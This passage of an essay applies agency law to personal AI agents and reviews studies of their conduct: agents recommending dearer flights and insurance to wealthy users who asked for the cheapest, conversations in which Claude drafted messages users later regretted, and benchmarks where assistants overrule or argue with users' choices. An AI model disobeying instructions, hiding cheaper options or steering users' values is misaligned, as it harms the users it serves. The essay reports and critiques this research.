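The law of agency offers an older standard. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, requires an agent to follow the principal's lawful instructions. If these are unclear, the agent should do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, based on the principal's words and conduct and the circumstances. An agent who thinks an instruction is foolish can say so, but must then carry it out or resign. This standard is close to the Model Spec's approach, and closer to serving Maya's wants than her welfare.

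Trustees, by contrast, hold property for other people's benefit, and those people usually can't give them orders. If Maya's house were in a trust, the trustee could buy Policy C over her objections and might be at fault for not doing so. Agents and trustees are both fiduciaries, who are legally required to put someone else's interests before their own, so a proposal to make AI agents "fiduciaries" doesn't settle whether they should obey.

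The duty of loyalty is harder for an AI agent to meet. A human agent may not act for the other side, or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else's purposes, unless the principal knows and agrees. AI developers design their agents to take instructions from several parties. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. If Maya reaches her agent through an app that her insurer built, the insurer's instructions can limit hers. An earlier version of OpenAI's rules, the *Model Spec* (2025), also listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. Publishing the document is a form of disclosure, but most users of an insurance app won't have read it.

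The last relevant duty is to inform the principal of any facts that they would want to know or that matter to the task. The constitution's example of the other bugs reflects the same duty. Software can meet this duty with little effort, but the agents in the next experiment mostly failed to.

### Agents that read their user's finances

Priyanshu and colleagues found that some agents recommended more expensive flights to rich users who had asked for the cheapest. They ran about 325,000 trials using 32 invented users, all called Alex, who differed in their finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The agent searched a fixed list of 200 options, which were either flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes in computer science, and recommended five. The prices never changed, so an agent could affect the cost only through what it recommended.

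The 13 models came from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families, and each ran under 14 conditions. In one, the agent had no information about the user. In others, it was given the user's whole profile, could look up the profile with or without one attribute blocked, or could open some or all of ten emails.

The main measure is the average price recommended to the 16 well-off users minus the average for the 16 poor ones. Eight models recommended dearer options to the well-off in every domain where enough of their answers were valid. These are the gaps for some of the models when they could look up the full profile:

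| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

The agents had no instructions about whether to take wealth into account. It is less clear how strongly they were told to favor the user, because the paper's introduction describes them as prompted to act in the user's best interest, while its list of limitations describes the system prompt as neutral.

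When a user just asks for a flight, recommending more expensive options to richer users isn't obviously a fault. An imitating agent would recommend what the user would buy, and rich people do buy better seats. An assisting agent might reasonably infer that $200 matters less to them. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that richer users might prefer the more expensive options. But the agents were inferring a person's preferences from those of a group, much as the digital twins did. Compared with an agent without that information, agents with access to private information recommended insurance that cost $172 a month more for well-off users but only $14 a month less for poor ones.

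When a user asks for the cheapest option, an agent has no good reason to recommend a more expensive one, and here the models differed greatly. The flight gap was $208 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. So the model with the largest overall effect mostly followed this instruction, and the paper's most alarming result comes largely from one older model. The prices are averages over five recommendations, so they don't show how expensive the first recommendation was.

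Setting a limit such as "under $200" worked better than asking for "the cheapest". It nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that agents interpret "cheapest" relative to their estimate of what the user can afford.

Privacy settings helped only when they blocked the right information. Blocking the financial attribute removed most of the gap, but blocking employment instead raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171, perhaps because the model then relied more on the financial information it could still access. Limiting access to mail could also widen the gap. Claude Opus 4.8's flight gap was $59 when it could open all ten emails and $248 when it could open only two. With the same two-email limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails first in 97% of trials. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances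 in 87% of trials but hardly used them.

Under agency law, an agent that recommends more expensive flights to someone who asked for the cheapest has disobeyed an instruction, and it has also failed to disclose the cheaper flight. It wasn't clearly disloyal, since no airline paid it a commission. It behaved more like an agent who thinks they know what the client can afford. The paper also argues that a tax email shouldn't influence a flight search at all. That standard is stricter than the law, which lets a human agent use what they know about a client for the client's benefit.

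### Conversations that users approve of

Those users were invented, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real ones in *Who's in Charge?*. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using software that summarises conversations without showing them to the researchers. The paper lists both Sharma and McCain as affiliated with Anthropic, so the company was partly examining its own product.

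The study defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A chat log rarely shows what somebody believes or does afterwards, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. It checks whether a conversation could distort the user's picture of reality, and whether the user hands over moral judgments or decisions and actions that depend on their values.

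Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the study counts as a risk factor. Hundreds of millions of people use AI, so even these rates add up to many conversations. The potential for harm was concentrated in conversations about subjects such as relationships and health.

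The distorted actions most resemble what a personal agent does. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner or prospect, and Claude wrote complete messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait. The users seemed to send them nearly unchanged. Some people later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, and one wrote that "it wasn't me". These users approved each message by asking for it and sending it, so an "approve" button wouldn't have protected them.

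Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. An agent trained on such ratings would learn to have more such conversations. A model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply when tested on invented requests.

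The ratings come only from people who chose to give feedback. Sharma and colleagues also point out that users may want to defer, and they don't count deference as harmful in itself. Asking an agent to handle the insurance, for example, can fit Maya's values. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. That could reflect new models, different users leaving feedback or growing trust in AI, and the study can't separate these.

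### Whether assistants hand decisions back

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested the same issue from the assistant's side in *HumanAgencyBench*. They gave 25 models 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviours that they think support human agency. OpenAI's o3 scored the replies by deducting points for listed faults. In a check with 468 people, o3's scores agreed moderately well with the average human score, and more closely than individual people's scores did.

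In the Defer Important Decisions test, a user asks the model to make a major life decision, such as whether to leave a job, and promises to act on the answer. The early versions were too easy because models always left the decision to the user, so the researchers added reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. A typical model then hesitated but still recommended a course of action.

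| Developer or model | Defer Important Decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic (average) | 59.5% |
| Google (average) | 42.5% |
| Meta (average) | 30.3% |
| OpenAI (average) | 26.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 48.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 3.5% |
| xAI (average) | 17.8% |

A low score here isn't always a fault. The user has asked for a decision, and an assistant that declines overrules that request in the name of the user's autonomy. Many patients, likewise, would rather have a relative decide. The benchmark assumes that nobody should leave such a choice to a chatbot after one message. That is sensible for quitting a job, but an assistant that declined would irritate Maya if she wanted someone else to pick a policy.

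Another of the six tests produced nearly the opposite ranking. In it, a simulated user with an odd value, such as caring a great deal about palindromes, has to choose between that value and a conventional benefit like money. Anthropic's models scored lowest, at 25.1%, because they tended to steer users towards the conventional benefit, while Meta's scored highest, at 56.2%. So the models most likely to hand back a decision were also the most likely to argue with the user's reasons. If Maya stays with her insurer out of loyalty, whether her agent argues with that reason matters more to her than whether it hands back the decision.

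The current version of the benchmark added five models to the original 20, but the newest are from the generation of GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, well behind the agents now on sale. Such behaviour can change quickly between generations. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on a test of refusing to act as a user's partner or therapist, while Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%. The newest models also asked clarifying questions far more often than most older ones, so an update could change what Maya's agent asks her.

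### What people would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each participant read about nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and chose how much of each task an AI system should do if it could do the whole task. Participants chose the entire task in 15% of answers, none of it in 16%, and something in between in the rest.

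People were most willing to delegate travel and communication, and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support, where 32% wanted no automation. They were divided on personal finance, which had the third-highest share wanting full automation (17.0%) and the second-highest share wanting none (18.7%). A single default setting for money would therefore suit many people badly.

Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much people would hand over. People would also hand over more if they expected to save money, and less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy was high for personal finance, but it made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors. People may therefore give an agent their bank statements despite their worries, and the flight experiment suggests that those worries are reasonable.

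Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and the person keeps the final say. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The evidence is suggestive, but weaker than the conclusion makes it sound. Of the 2,156 usable written answers about how the AI should work, 66% contained a request for help or collaboration and 48% contained a request for the AI to do the task itself, with some containing both. Only 8.8% contained an explicit request to review, approve or override what it did. The question was open-ended, so the other participants may have taken that control for granted or not thought about it. Everyone in the sample had used AI before, and most viewed it positively.

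Some participants wanted evidence after the fact and didn't want to approve each step. One wanted an agent to cancel a subscription and then show proof. For Maya's insurance, the equivalent would be to send her the policy, with the flood exclusion marked, while she can still cancel.
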